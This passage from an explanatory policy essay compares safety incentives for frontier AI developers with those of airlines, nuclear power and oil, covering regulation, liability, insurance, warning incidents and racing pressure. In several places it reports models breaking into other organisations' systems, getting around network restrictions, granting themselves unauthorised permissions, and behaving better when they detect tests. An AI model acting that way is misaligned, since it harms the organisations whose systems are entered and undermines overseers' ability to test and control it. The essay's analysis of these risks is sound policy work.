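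The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue for the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue is about $138 million, less than the company earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026. The power to withdraw a model is therefore the larger threat, just as reactor owners feared closure more than fines. That power will influence developers only if they believe the Commission would use it.

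The United States relies mainly on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, but only from 2028. Amodei has called for mandatory testing and a power to block dangerous models, so federal regulators probably have neither.

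A voluntary standard can still matter in court. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common. In 1932 a tugboat owner lost a case because the boat had no working radio. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court reasoned that a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer that ignored an inexpensive safeguard might lose for the same reason. But courts can act only after the harm, so they are a poor substitute for inspectors.

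David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggests that insurers could help enforce the accord. If staff report a safety problem internally, the insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover executives who are later sued over it. This gives executives a reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage reports.

Inspectors also need records they can check. Aviation software must meet DO-178C, a standard that requires developers to document their work throughout the software's life. AI has no standard of comparable authority. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't measure a system's risk may be too strict or too lenient, and that AI companies can move to countries with weaker rules.

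Rules that apply only at product release would miss some of the danger. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test rather than in customer use. Evaluators working inside AI companies would be the closest equivalent to reactor inspectors, who can walk around the plant every day.

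### Warnings from small accidents

AI developers had plenty of warnings in 2026, when several companies' models broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents are more informative than the cuts and falls BP counted at Texas City, which had little to do with explosions. Anthropic's prospectus describes models getting around network restrictions and giving themselves unauthorised permissions, which is a minor version of the loss of control that people fear most. The break-ins led companies to delay some of their work.

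The warnings may stop while the danger remains. A model may behave better when it detects a test, so a month without incidents could mean that the model has improved or has become better at detecting tests. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic also says unexpected abilities can develop in training and go unnoticed until after release.

Airlines can learn from thousands of flights by the same type of aircraft, but AI developers replace their models every few months. A safe record for one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Insurers have the same difficulty, because AI has a short history of losses and the technology keeps changing. Flaws may still carry over from one model to the next. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns that models that help build their successors could pass on errors that are hard to detect or correct.

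The amount of warning also depends on whether capabilities grow steadily. If one model is suddenly far more capable than the last, its predecessors' small accidents may reveal little about the large ones it could cause. Askell and colleagues doubt that market pressure or liability would help much in that case, because both work mainly after something has gone wrong.

### Work that improves both safety and output

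Some AI safety work pays for itself, just as preventing shutdowns does for a reactor owner. A coding agent that ignores instructions is dangerous and annoying to use, so its developer should want to fix it even if it cares only about sales. Askell and colleagues also argue that safer systems tend to be worth more to customers.

They also give examples of safety measures that reduce output. Limiting the speed of self-driving cars makes them safer but less useful, and a company that refuses to build a facial recognition system loses the revenue.

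In its prospectus, Anthropic describes much of its safety work as expensive. It calls the work "resource-intensive" and the returns unclear, and says it must divide limited funds between safety, computing power and costly staff. Lawyers had reason to emphasize the downsides, but Anthropic would have had little reason to list safety work as a risk if it reliably paid for itself.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that documenting safety work reduces a company's exposure to lawsuits, and that strict documentation helped innovation in aviation by making liability more predictable. They reason from other industries and have not measured the effect at AI companies. Their argument is also weaker for kinds of harm that have not yet led to large damages awards.

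The least profitable AI safety work is like maintaining a reactor's emergency generator. A monitor that might one day catch a model deceiving its developers doesn't benefit today's customers, who will probably never know whether it works. Competition therefore gives developers much less reason to pay for the monitor than to improve the behaviour customers see every day.

### How much being first is worth

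Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead in capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. No company turned a lead into lasting dominance during that time, which is good evidence that the first company to get ahead has not so far captured most of the rewards.

Anthropic's sales support the same conclusion. Thezvi reports that its revenue grew by 45 percent even in its weak third quarter of 2026. Falling behind may have slowed Anthropic's growth, but the company did not lose its market.

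But frequent changes of leader also mean that the race is close, and in Dafoe's account close races create the most pressure to cut corners. A six-week delay is nearly as long as a typical lead. Whether a company can afford the delay depends on how much the lead is worth. Suppose waiting reduces a company's chance of taking the next lead from 60 percent to 30 percent. If seven weeks in front would bring an extra $2 billion, the delay costs $600 million on average, which a large developer could easily afford. If the next lead would be permanent and worth $500 billion, the same delay costs $150 billion on average.

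Like RAND, Askell and colleagues are unsure whether being first brings a large advantage. They think AI might be a perpetual race, in which companies still hurry to stay ahead when the gap is small.

Short leads should make it easier for rivals to agree on safety. Askell and colleagues say competitors are more likely to cooperate when a company loses little by holding back alone and gains little by breaking the agreement. If a lead lasts seven weeks, a company that holds back can recover in the next round, and one that breaks the agreement gains only a few weeks. They say trust also helps, but it is harder to establish while outsiders cannot confirm what a developer has delayed.

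Companies will act on what they expect the next lead to be worth, however short earlier leads were. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without AI that improves itself. If self-improving AI gives the leader a permanent lead, the record since 2024 will be a poor guide to how long future leads last. A company that expects a permanent lead will race as though the prize were enormous, even if it turns out to be wrong. Epoch's count may also miss some leads if it covers only released models. Anthropic, for example, held back Mythos for about four months.

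The table compares the position of AI developers at the end of November 2026 with three older industries.

| Condition | Airlines | Nuclear power | Oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm loses heavily from an accident | Partly: shares and bookings usually fall only a little | Yes for lost output, but the law limits liability to outsiders | Yes for BP, much less for small drillers | Yes up to the firm's assets, but not for the worst disasters |
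| Customers or insurers can tell who is safe | Passengers mostly cannot | Electricity buyers cannot, but rival operators inspect each other | Insurers could in Texas | Barely: models are hard to test and cover is tiny |
| A regulator sets a minimum and inspects | Yes, though Boeing's staff did much of the checking on the 737 MAX | Yes, with inspectors at each plant | Partly: inspectors seldom examined refineries fully for explosion risks | Partly in the EU; mostly voluntary in the US |
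| Small accidents give warning of large ones | Yes, though airlines report many incidents themselves | Partly: shutdowns reveal faults, but not in idle backup equipment | Poorly: Texas City had few minor injuries | Partly: many warnings, but models change quickly and may recognise tests |
| The same work improves safety and output | Partly: maintenance prevents breakdowns, but managers can postpone it | Yes for equipment that keeps the reactor running, less so for backups | Often not: extra tests and flares cost time or money | Partly: yes for following instructions, less so for guarding against rare disasters |
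| Being first does not take most of the prize | Yes for airlines, less so for aircraft makers | Yes: reactors sell nearly all they produce | Yes for crude sold at the world price, less so for drilling rights | Yes so far, but perhaps not if AI improves itself |
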